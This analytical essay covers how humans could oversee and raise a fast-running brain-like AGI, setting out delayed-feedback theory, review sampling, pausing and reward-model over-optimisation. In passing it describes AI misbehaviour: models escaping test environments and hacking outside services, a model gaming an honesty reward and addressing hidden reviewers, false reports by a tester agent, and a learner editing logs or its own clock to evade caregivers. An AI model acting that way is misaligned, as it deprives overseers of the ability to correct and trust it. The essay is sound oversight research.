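In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the typical delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. If every delay in that range were equally likely, the credit for each signal would be split among about 18 of the robot's decisions. For a robot that decided 1,000 times as often, it would be split among about 18,000.

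The COACH method assumes a fixed delay between a robot's action and a person's feedback. It applies each signal to the robot's action a set number of steps earlier and, with less weight, to the actions before that. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the original COACH used a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. They adapted the method to Minecraft, where their program acted about once a second and a delay of one step was enough. People taught it simple tasks with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

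The same reaction times would require much larger corrections if each learner made decisions 1,000 times as often.

| Learner | Reaction time | Steps back | Subjective delay at k = 1,000 | Steps back at k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | 0.2 seconds | 6 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 6,000 |
| Minecraft program | just over 1 second | 1 | about 17 minutes | about 1,000 |

A program can easily look back 6,000 steps, but human reaction times vary, so a fixed correction would often miss the right action by thousands of steps. Navidi (2020), in *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training*, adds that reaction time depends on the teacher, how complex the surroundings are and how ambiguous the action is. A caregiver who attaches her judgment to a log entry avoids this guesswork, though her judgment still arrives late.

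Delay can cancel the benefit of human help. In the maze experiments in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a program that added human signals to its ordinary reward outperformed one without human help when the signals were prompt. When the researchers delayed the signals, the two programs did about equally well. Rarer feedback slowed every method they tried. *Deep TAMER* (2017) stores each human signal and learns from it many times to make up for scarce feedback, but it did particularly badly in the maze when feedback was rare.

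When the trainer sends no signal, TAMER doesn't update its predictions, because she may have stopped paying attention. This would suit a fast learner well, because it wouldn't take a caregiver's silence overnight as approval. The children in Moffitt's review seemed to infer approval when an expected punishment never came.

### What a delay costs

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, which is how much worse the learner did than it would have done by following the best fixed strategy from the start. Suppose a learner often has to give its caregivers bad news, and they approve of 60 per cent of its tactful reports and 50 per cent of its blunt ones. Each blunt report costs it 0.1 approvals on average. If it makes 1,000 reports and 200 of them are blunt, its regret is

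200 × 0.1 = 20 approvals

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how regret grows when results arrive late. In their model, a timestamp links each result to the choice that produced it, so the learner always knows which choice to credit and any extra regret comes from the delay.

The answer depends on whether the world stays the same. In a stochastic problem, each option's results vary at random but the odds never change. In an adversarial problem, the results can change at any moment and in the most inconvenient way, though nobody has to be causing this on purpose. Let R(n) be the regret after n choices with no delay, and let τ be a constant delay, counted in choices. Up to constant factors, the limits on regret are

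stochastic: R(n) + τ

adversarial: (τ + 1) × R(n ÷ (τ + 1))

In the stochastic case, the learner makes its first τ choices before seeing any results. After that, its information is always old but still accurate, so the delay adds a fixed amount to its total loss.

In the adversarial case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary learning program. After each copy makes a choice, the others make the next choices while it waits for the result. No copy acts on late information, but each learns from only a small share of the results. Weinberger and Ordentlich had used this method in 2002 for a constant delay of τ choices. They showed that no method could do better in the worst case if the learner finds out how every option would have turned out. Their proof uses a world that changes once every τ + 1 choices, so each result arrives after the conditions it describes have passed.

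For many learning problems, R(n) is roughly √n. Suppose a learner at k = 1,000 makes one choice per subjective second and its caregivers take ten real seconds to judge each one, so τ = 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, the limits on regret are as follows.

| Choices made | Subjective time | No delay | Late, stochastic | Late, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 12 days | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
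| 100 million | 3.2 years | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |

If the odds stay the same, the delay accounts for most of the total in the first few days, but after three years the total is only twice what it would be without the delay. If the odds can change at any time, the limit is about a hundred times as high as it would be without the delay, however long the learner runs.

Some things stay the same as a learner grows up, and others change. People will probably still dislike being lied to in a year, but the learner's abilities, the situations it gets into and what its caregivers expect of it all change.

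### Four reviews in a childhood

Medical researchers face a similar problem because they often have to treat a whole group of patients before they learn how any of them did. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied how many such groups, or batches, a trial of two treatments needs. A bandit problem, named after an old term for a slot machine, involves repeatedly choosing between options whose payoffs are unknown.

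Their method gives each treatment to half the patients in a batch and then compares the results. If one treatment is clearly better, everyone gets it from then on. Otherwise the next batch is split too. If there is still no clear winner before the final batch, everyone in that batch gets whichever treatment has done better so far.

For T choices, about log log T batches are enough to bring the worst-case regret close to what a learner could achieve with a result after every choice. This number grows extremely slowly and is about four for ten million choices. In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and normally distributed results, five batches did better than a standard method that used about 50. The standard method usually had lower regret in the other simulations, but it can be impractical. If each batch of results takes six months to arrive, a study using the batched method would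 take a year and a half, while one using the standard method could take 28 years.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options and proved that about log log T batches are also necessary, even if the learner can decide along the way when each batch ends. In its simulations with three options and 50,000 choices, four batches nearly matched continuous feedback. Under a stricter standard, a learner must settle quickly when one option is much better than the rest. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that about log T batches are enough to meet this standard to within a constant factor.

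Batches work better if the first is very short and each one is longer than the last. With five equal batches, the learner spends the first fifth of its life without any feedback, even if one option is terrible. Suppose a learner at k = 1,000 grows up over 20 subjective years and makes one choice per subjective minute. Perchet and colleagues' formula for five batches, without its smaller correction factors, gives roughly this schedule.

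| End of batch | Learner's age | Wall-clock time since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| Second | 6 months | 4½ hours |
| Third | 4 years | 1½ days |
| Fourth | 12 years | 4⅓ days |
| Fifth | 20 years | 7⅓ days |

Caregivers would have to give feedback only four times, since the learner can't use feedback that arrives after the last batch. A human family could easily keep to that schedule.

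The family would still have more choices to judge than it has time for. The theory limits how often feedback arrives but assumes that each delivery includes a result for every choice so far. By the second review, the learner has made about 270,000 choices. Judging them at ten seconds each would take about 760 hours, and the family has had four and a half hours.

### Where the comparison with childhood fails

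A bandit learner chooses from a fixed list of options, so it knows what it needs to once it has tried each one often enough. A growing mind, however, keeps discovering new options. At four it might have settled on telling the truth about its mistakes, and at nine discover that it can edit the log where its caregivers would find them, which no earlier review would have covered.

The theory also treats mistakes as reversible. A blunt report loses a tenth of an approval, and the next report starts afresh. But a learner that publishes someone's private messages can't take them back. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites several later works on delayed feedback in problems where an action changes the situation the learner faces next. But regret is still a total, in which thousands of small successes could offset one terrible act.

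Another assumption is that the learner's goal is always the reward. A bandit program has no other goal, so it uses whatever feedback it gets. If a learner's goals shifted between its second and third reviews, it might treat the third as an obstacle and use it mainly to learn how to pass the fourth.

In a stochastic problem, an action earns the same average rating whenever the learner takes it. MacGlashan and colleagues found that human ratings don't work like this. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, fairly well or very well. In the third, it always took the same path, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

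| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
| --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Fairly good | −18.3 |
| Very good | −10.8 |

People were rating the dog's progress as well as its step. That can be good teaching, because it encourages a poor learner and keeps pushing a better one, but the teacher has to know how the learner has behaved lately. Suppose a caregiver last dealt with a learner when it lied constantly. A week later she sees it tell a half-truth and praises the improvement. At k = 1,000, the learner may have been completely honest for the past 15 years of its own time. Her praise, which would have been right for the learner she remembers, may then reward its first step back towards lying.

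### A program that predicts human judgments

Caregivers can't judge hundreds of thousands of choices, so a program would have to judge most of them. A reward model does this by learning from human judgments to predict how people would rate new behaviour. TAMER's predictor was an early reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the approach work for more complicated behaviour in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

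They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. The reward model gave the clips scores, A and B, and learned to predict people's answers with the formula

chance that a person prefers the first clip = e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

If the first clip scores two points higher, for example, the model predicts that 88 per cent of people will prefer it. The program then practised on its own to earn high scores, while people went on judging new clips.

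People judged less than 1 per cent of the program's behaviour. Arumugam and colleagues note that even with hundreds or thousands of human judgments, the program needed millions of steps of practice for some tasks. This arrangement suits a fast learner, because the reward model can give feedback at the learner's own speed and people need to judge only a small sample.

But the sample has to stay up to date. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the human judgments at the start. In Pong, the resulting program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The early clips showed a beginner, and people's judgments of a beginner probably did little to show what a player should do once it can return every ball. DAgger addresses the same problem for learners that copy an expert, by asking the expert about situations the learner has reached.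 A capable learner may also find and exploit a reward model's errors, which is a bigger danger when the model replaces human judges entirely.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both the reward model and the assistant about once a week, using people's judgments of the latest versions. This produced a better assistant than training on the same amount of data from earlier versions only.

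More recent research compares online training, in which a judge rates what the current model produces, with offline training on a fixed set of judgments. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The offline models were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer but worse at writing good answers. If the same happened in an upbringing, a learner taught from old judgments might recognise a kind act but not reliably choose one.

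Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also tested a method between offline and fully online training. They only occasionally updated the version of the model that produced the training answers, so the judged answers were often slightly out of date. This worked about as well as fully online training, and both did much better than offline training.

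That result is encouraging for batched feedback and agrees with what bandit theory would predict. However, the judges in that experiment were programs, and the model had only a limited amount of training to change between updates, while a fast learner could have many years.

### Nineteen years between reviews

Bai and colleagues' weekly schedule suited an assistant that stayed the same until its next round of training. A brain-like AGI would keep learning all week. The amount it lives through without human guidance is

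unguided experience = k × time between reviews

At k = 1,000, weekly reviews are about 19 years apart in the learner's time. If the learner consulted a reward model between reviews, the model's predictions would still be based on what people thought of the learner at the last review, when it was comparatively an infant.

Caregivers could instead decide the longest gap they will allow and work out how often they would need to review the learner.

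| Longest gap allowed, in subjective time | Reviews at k = 10 | Reviews at k = 100 | Reviews at k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | every 2.4 hours | every 14 minutes | every 86 seconds |
| One week | every 17 hours | every 1.7 hours | every 10 minutes |
| One month | every 3 days | every 7 hours | every 43 minutes |
| One year | every 5 weeks | every 3.7 days | every 9 hours |

At k = 10, one person could manage a review every subjective week. At k = 1,000, people would have to work in shifts day and night and finish each review within ten minutes to keep the same schedule. Monthly reviews are more realistic, but a two-year-old child can change a good deal in a month.

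### What a sample can miss

Reviewers can look at only part of what happens in each gap. If a learner misbehaves in a fraction p of its tasks and a caregiver reviews n of them at random, the chance that she sees at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a learner at k = 1,000 does one task per subjective hour, or 168,000 tasks in a wall-clock week. A caregiver who works 40 hours that week and spends five minutes on each review can review 480 of them.

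| How often the learner misbehaves | Cases in one week | Chance that 480 reviews include one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 task in 100 | 1,680 | 99% |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 168 | 38% |
| 1 task in 10,000 | about 17 | 5% |

At k = 1, the same learner would do only 168 tasks a week, and the caregiver could check every one. With a faster learner, she is no less likely to find a fault in 480 reviews, but the fault can do harm many more times before she finds it.

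More caregivers would help here. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a rare fault that occurs in a fraction p of tasks, they need to review about 3 ÷ p tasks. A fault in one task per thousand takes about 3,000 reviews, or 250 hours at five minutes each, which seven people could do in a week. A fault in one task per ten thousand would take more than sixty people a week.

The formula assumes that caregivers recognise misbehaviour when they see it and that the learner can't influence which tasks they review or what the records show. It also assumes that the fault is equally common throughout the gap, but a learner that is changing may have developed it recently. Suppose it began to lie in one task out of ten, but only in the last ten subjective weeks of a 1,000-week gap. That averages one lie per thousand tasks over the gap, and 480 reviews spread evenly would probably miss it. If the caregiver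 used 50 of her reviews on the last ten weeks, her chance of finding a lie would exceed 99 per cent.

### Which matters more, the delay or the change?

Delay matters for a fast learner mainly because it gives the learner time to change. If a caregiver takes eight hours to answer a question about honesty, and the learner has lived through eleven months by then, her answer may address habits it has dropped and miss ones it has picked up. Her answer would still fit after a year if the learner hadn't changed.

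Arumugam and colleagues' Minecraft method includes a way to measure how far old feedback has gone out of date. The program stores human signals and reuses them, but it multiplies each one by a weight:

weight = chance of taking the same action now ÷ chance of taking it then

If a learner's chance of lying in some situation has fallen from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, an old signal about that lie gets a weight of 0.05. If the chance has risen from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, the signal gets a weight of 20. The correction then has a large effect just when the learner needs it, but any error the caregiver made is also multiplied by 20. If the learner has invented a new kind of lie, there is no old signal to reweight.

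The weight also can't correct for a change in what the caregiver would say. In the dog experiment, people's ratings of the same step changed with the dog's earlier behaviour, so an old rating may be wrong even if the learner is just as likely to take that step today.

The amount of change between reviews depends on how quickly the learner develops as well as on its speed:

change between reviews = k × time between reviews × change per subjective year

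A mature learner might change less in five subjective years than an infant does in one month. Caregivers could leave a settled adult alone for longer, as in the batch schedule, but its development may not be gradual. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared ordinary neural networks with networks trained to learn new tasks from few examples. The ordinary networks learned the strongest patterns in a task first and the weaker ones later, while the networks trained to learn quickly picked up almost all of them at once. The tasks were small mathematical problems, so this is weak evidence about moral development. But a brain-like AGI that learned from few examples might go through what look like several stages of childhood between two reviews, and its caregivers would have no chance to correct it during any of them.

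When an action can't be undone, delayed feedback is a problem even if the learner's character doesn't change. A learner that can send messages or move money at its own speed could do serious harm in ten seconds. Caregivers would have to approve such actions in advance, however long the wait seemed to the learner.

For most other guidance, developers could schedule reviews by how much the learner has changed. They could give it the same varied set of test situations every subjective day, without telling it which were tests, and call its caregivers whenever its behaviour had shifted by more than an agreed amount. The caregivers might get a call every few minutes in the first few subjective months and sleep through the night during a calm stretch of adulthood.

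## Could the learner be slowed to human speed while people teach it?

A computer that can run a mind at k = 1,000 can also run it at k = 1 or pause it. Caregivers could then answer a brain-like AGI as promptly as they would a child. The upbringing would take longer, and how much longer depends mostly on how many hours of human company the learner needs and how many conversations it can have at once.

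### Slowing and pausing

The simplest schedule is to run the learner at k = 1 for its whole childhood. Its caregivers could keep up with it as well as parents keep up with a child, but 20 years of experience would take 20 years unless many copies divided the experience among themselves, as in Cannell's plan.

Developers could instead run the learner at k = 1 only while people are with it, and at full speed while it reads, practises or watches videos. A smile that takes a caregiver 200 milliseconds would then take 200 milliseconds for the learner too.

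People could also let the learner run fast but pause it whenever it is waiting for a reply, so that the answer seems to it to come at once. Some AI products already work a little like this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a task if the company's model Astra seems to be doing something unauthorised. The user may then have to review the action before Astra continues.

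For credit assignment, pausing works even better than k = 1. A parent who needs ten seconds to find the right words misses the two-second dopamine window, but a paused learner wouldn't notice ten seconds, or even a whole night. It also couldn't practise the wrong thing while it waited. If the software tester had been paused until someone checked its first false report, it would have filed one instead of 8,000.

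However, something has to trigger the pause. A program can stop the learner whenever it asks a question, but a learner that snatches a toy and sees nothing wrong with it won't ask. Even if a caregiver hit a pause button within 200 milliseconds, a learner running at k = 1,000 would already have experienced more than three minutes. Pausing also doesn't suit a game or a family dinner, because people keep moving while the learner is stopped and would seem to jump to new positions each time it restarted. Pausing works best for questions and considered judgments, while running the learner at human speed (k = 1) works better for ordinary socializing.

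An automatic alarm could catch some of what the learner doesn't ask about, as long as it stops the learner before calling anyone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described an alarm that pages staff if a model seems to have broken a critical security rule. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A learner at k = 1,000 would live through about three weeks in that half hour. Anthropic uses a different order for models that try to escape a test environment. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a program blocks the action and ends the task as well as alerting a human.

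Pausing the learner until people reply keeps replies from arriving late, but the learner then takes more calendar time to gain the same experience. At k = 1,000, 20 years of experience take 7.3 days without pauses. Pausing ten seconds for a reply every subjective hour would add about 20 days, if caregivers worked in shifts around the clock. Pausing that long every subjective minute would add more than three years.

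### How long the upbringing would take

Suppose the learner runs at k = 1 with people and at full speed the rest of the time. Let H be its total hours of experience, h the hours it spends with people, and p the number of conversations that copies of it hold in parallel. An hour of company takes an hour of wall-clock time, but p conversations get through p such hours at once, so the live part takes h ÷ p hours. The learner gets through the remaining H − h hours k times as fast. The wall-clock time for the whole upbringing is therefore

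T = h/p + (H − h)/k

Twenty years contain 175,200 hours. With 5,000 hours of company, one conversation at a time and k = 1,000,

T = 5,000 + 170,200/1,000 ≈ 5,170 hours, or about 215 days

With ten conversations at a time, it would take 28 days. Developers would have to merge what the ten copies had learned, but Byrnes thinks little would be lost. These figures also assume that people work in shifts day and night. If people were available for only eight hours a day, one conversation at a time would take more than 20 months.

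Without any live contact, the upbringing would take 7.3 days. In general, the delay that live contact adds is

delay = h × (1/p − 1/k)

With one conversation at a time, that is 208 days at k = 1,000 and still 188 days at k = 10. Faster chips can't shorten the delay, so developers would have to reduce the live hours or hold more conversations in parallel. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Anders Sandberg, 2018) describes a similar limit in computing, Amdahl's law. Adding processors speeds up a task only so far, because some steps have to wait for others to finish.

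### Forty-one minutes a day

Neither slowing nor pausing gives the learner more company. Spread over 20 subjective years, 5,000 hours of company come to about 41 minutes a day. If the learner spent an hour with people and then ran at full speed for two minutes while they were away, it would live through about 33 hours without them.

Shorter visits would help. After ten minutes with its caregivers, the learner could run fast for 20 seconds, which is nearly six hours of its own time. Developers would also have to pause it whenever the caregivers were away for longer than that, such as overnight.

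The formula also gives the price of more company. This table uses k = 1,000 and 20 years of experience.

| Share of experience spent with people | One conversation at a time | Ten at a time | A hundred at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.3 days | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |
| 3% (5,000 hours) | 215 days | 28 days | 9 days |
| 25% | 5 years | 188 days | 24 days |
| 50% | 10 years | 1 year | 40 days |
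| 100% | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |

If 41 minutes a day is enough, a developer could manage it fairly easily. If the learner needs people around for half its childhood, only a developer with a great many caregivers and a reliable way to merge copies could finish raising it within a few months.

### Would the delay be too long?

Byrnes objected that a team that insists on live contact would lose to one that doesn't. The objection is strongest if developers need many attempts in a row. Ten attempts with one conversation at a time would take nearly six years, while a rival without caregivers would need 73 days. With ten conversations at a time, the ten attempts would take about nine months.

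Not every attempt has to start from scratch, though. In February 2026, Anthropic was training a model called Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

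Similarly, a developer who found that a learner had started lying at 12 could go back to a copy saved at 11 and repeat only a year's worth of live hours. This depends on noticing the lying soon after it starts. It also wouldn't help if the fault were in the learner's social instincts, because the developer would have to change those and start over.

It is hard to say whether seven months is long for a current AI project, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't give the length of a whole training project in their accounts of the 2026 pauses. According to Cannell, GPT-3's training took a few months. In a project of that length, 28 days would fit easily, but 215 days probably wouldn't.

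We can also judge the delay by what a rival could do in the meantime. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", meaning that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Moving from "High" to "Critical" took about seven months, roughly as long as raising one learner through one conversation at a time.

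Sandberg warns about "fastest takes all" contests, in which being fast matters more than being good. He cites a model by Armstrong and others in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. If safety work slows progress, the race tends to end with an unsafe AI, and the risk rises if the teams know about each other's progress. The hours caregivers spend teaching the learner would be safety work that slows progress.

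### Delays that developers accepted in 2026

AI companies sometimes pause training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research."

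OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

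The two pauses add up to 25 days. Holding ten conversations in parallel would add about 21 days to an upbringing, so OpenAI has already accepted a delay of that size in one year. Holding one conversation at a time would add more than eight times the length of the two pauses combined.

Anthropic accepted delays too. After its models had got into real computer systems during tests, it paused higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. In April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month, though this didn't stop training. Earlier in the year it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features.

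These cases are only moderate evidence that developers would wait for a human upbringing. The pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers continued. Both of OpenAI's pauses also followed a specific incident, but leaving out human caregivers would not cause anything so obvious. OpenAI could resume training once it had repaired its defences, whereas live contact with people would delay every new upbringing.

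Developers do accept some permanent costs, however. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. That makes each run more expensive, but a company with enough chips needn't finish any later. Paying for more caregivers to raise p would be a similar cost.

Slowing down for safety is also fairly new. In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cybersecurity.

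### Waiting if rivals wait

Anthropic's written policy shows how much a developer's willingness to wait can depend on its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But an insider who pushed for the later change points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

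Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's commitments to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the more careful ones would find it harder to keep doing useful safety research.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two situations in which it will delay development of highly capable models as needed:

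- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case. It will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

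By the same reasoning, a developer a month ahead of its rivals could hold ten conversations in parallel, but it would need a lead of about seven months to hold one at a time. With no lead, it would wait only if its rivals did too. If every developer gave its learners 5,000 hours of company at the same p, none would fall behind. In August 2026, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Such an agreement could also cover live contact, though inspectors would have to check that the hours were real and that the learner had been running at k = 1.

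### Stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered slowing an AI for another reason, to help people keep control of it. In a method he calls stunting, developers could limit an AI's abilities by restricting its processing speed, its memory or the information it can reach.

A summary published by IEET, an ethics institute, lists stunting among Bostrom's methods of capability control, along with boxing (confining the AI), incentives and tripwires. He distinguishes these from motivation selection, which means giving the AI goals that serve people's interests. Slowing a learner during childhood combines the two approaches, because it limits the learner's speed so that people have time to influence what it wants. Limiting its memory would be less useful, since the learner might forget what its caregivers taught it.

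Bostrom thinks people would have to impose such limits before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have too great an advantage for anyone to constrain it. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on his chapter, also objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence.

That objection matters less for a childhood, because caregivers want to slow the learner only until they have finished teaching it. But the limit has to hold until then. A 15-year-old learner that was already a skilled programmer might work out how to change its own clock, and it would have many fast, unsupervised hours to try. Developers could control the clock from a separate machine that the learner can't reach, which is a form of boxing. Or they could run the learner at k = 1 for more of its adolescence, though its upbringing would take longer.

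### The learner's own interests

Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious even if their developers try to prevent it. If he is right, the schedule could matter to the learner as well as to the people raising it.

Leaving the learner at full speed while it waits may well be the worst choice. At k = 1,000, a learner with human social instincts could experience each night as 11 months of missing its caregivers. Pausing it would prevent that. Sandberg argues that for people, organisations and software, the amount of change puts identity at risk, rather than the length of time in itself. A paused learner doesn't change, so on this view even a long pause would leave it the same individual.

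A paused learner could still lose something, because events would continue without it. Sandberg also points out that the order of events often matters and missed moments can't be recovered. A learner paused for a year might find that its favourite caregiver had changed jobs, or that people had made a decision about its future while it couldn't object. It might also fear pauses if it didn't trust anyone to restart it. Short pauses with a fixed end would carry less of this risk than open-ended ones.

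Running at k = 1 has a different drawback. In each slow hour, the learner gives up 999 hours it could have lived in the same wall-clock time. If it still gets its full 20 years, they only take longer by the calendar, and it doesn't feel the delay. It may also gain from the slow hours, since Sandberg argues that people can have relationships only if they can respond to each other meaningfully.

But he also notes that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another. If a learner had machine friends that ran at k = 1,000 all day, they would live through nearly six weeks during its one-hour dinner with its human family, so it might want to cut the dinner short.

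## Could faster stand-ins take the caregivers' place?

A stand-in caregiver guides the learner at the learner's own speed. It could be a reward model, an AI teacher, a simulated family or an emulated person. At k = 1,000, a stand-in could answer within two milliseconds and keep the learner company all night. Developers already train language models with reward models and AI teachers, and both work fairly well while people keep checking the results. It is much harder to see how a stand-in could replace people altogether, because it would need good values before it could teach them to the learner.

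### When people can't review everything

Companies have started to hand human judgment over to programs at speedups far below a thousandfold. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests each in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

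Total pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and the company turned to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
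| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People signed off on more work without examining more of it closely.

The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, though that measure misses many kinds of defect. This was also a single company, and its developers chose when to start using AI. Still, doubling output was enough to make programs the main reviewers. A learner at k = 1,000 would put far more pressure on its caregivers to hand their reviewing to programs. Its mistakes might also be harder to notice than bad code, which often crashes, because a learner with slightly wrong values may work perfectly well.

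### Practising against a reward model

A reward model can score everything a fast learner does, but its scores only approximate people's judgements. Suppose caregivers usually prefer a learner that apologises after doing harm. The reward model might then give high scores to any apology, and the learner might start apologising for things it intends to do again. Researchers call it over-optimisation when a learner raises its score in ways that make its behaviour worse.

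In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgments, and then trained language models to score well with the proxy. The gold scores rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy scores kept rising.

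The researchers tracked how far each model had moved from its starting point. They used a quantity called KL divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives to its answers before and after training. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then for reinforcement learning

change in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the training helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors start to matter. Both depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. Setting the slope of this curve to zero shows that the gold score peaks at

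d = e^(α/β − 1)

If the formula still holds beyond the peak, the learner loses all its gains by the time d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. With made-up values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the peak comes at d = 7.4 and the gains are gone at d = 20. The gold model would then score the learner no higher than before training, even though the proxy's score might be higher than ever.

The curve depends on how far the learner has moved, not on how long it took. If a learner at human speed would need nearly three years to pass the peak, the same learner at k = 1,000 could pass it in a day. Its caregivers couldn't tell from the reward model's scores that anything had gone wrong, so they would have to judge some of its recent behaviour themselves and check whether their ratings were falling.

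Larger reward models delay the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also compared learners of different sizes. The larger ones performed better overall and gained less from training, but they peaked at about the same distance from their starting point as the smaller ones. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a more capable learner doesn't automatically exploit a reward model sooner. However, these learners were language models answering prompts, and none had years to study its judge. Penalising them for moving away from their starting point did not measurably improve the gold score they reached at a given distance.

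Later research has found the same problem in some newer methods, which train a model directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained this way also improve and then get worse, and that the same formula fits them well. Smaller models were more likely to rely on simple cues such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. Developers can reduce over-optimisation by combining several reward models and treating their scores cautiously, which helps even when a quarter of the training labels are wrong.

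Caregivers of a fast learner would most like to know how far it can safely change before they need to supply more judgments. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier studies often took the reward model as given and didn't examine how much change its training data could support. The paper addresses this question, but accurate scaling laws remain a future goal. Without them, caregivers would have to stop the learner often to check whether it had changed too far.

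### AI teachers with written principles

Caregivers could also write down what they value and let an AI apply it. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, called constitutional AI, in 2022, and *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a version of it as a point of comparison. People write a list of principles, and a language model uses principles picked at random from the list to choose between pairs of answers. A reward model then learns from those choices. Once people have written the principles, the program can apply them millions of times.

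More recent versions let the judging model reason before it chooses. They also have it judge each pair twice, to cancel out any preference for whichever answer comes first.

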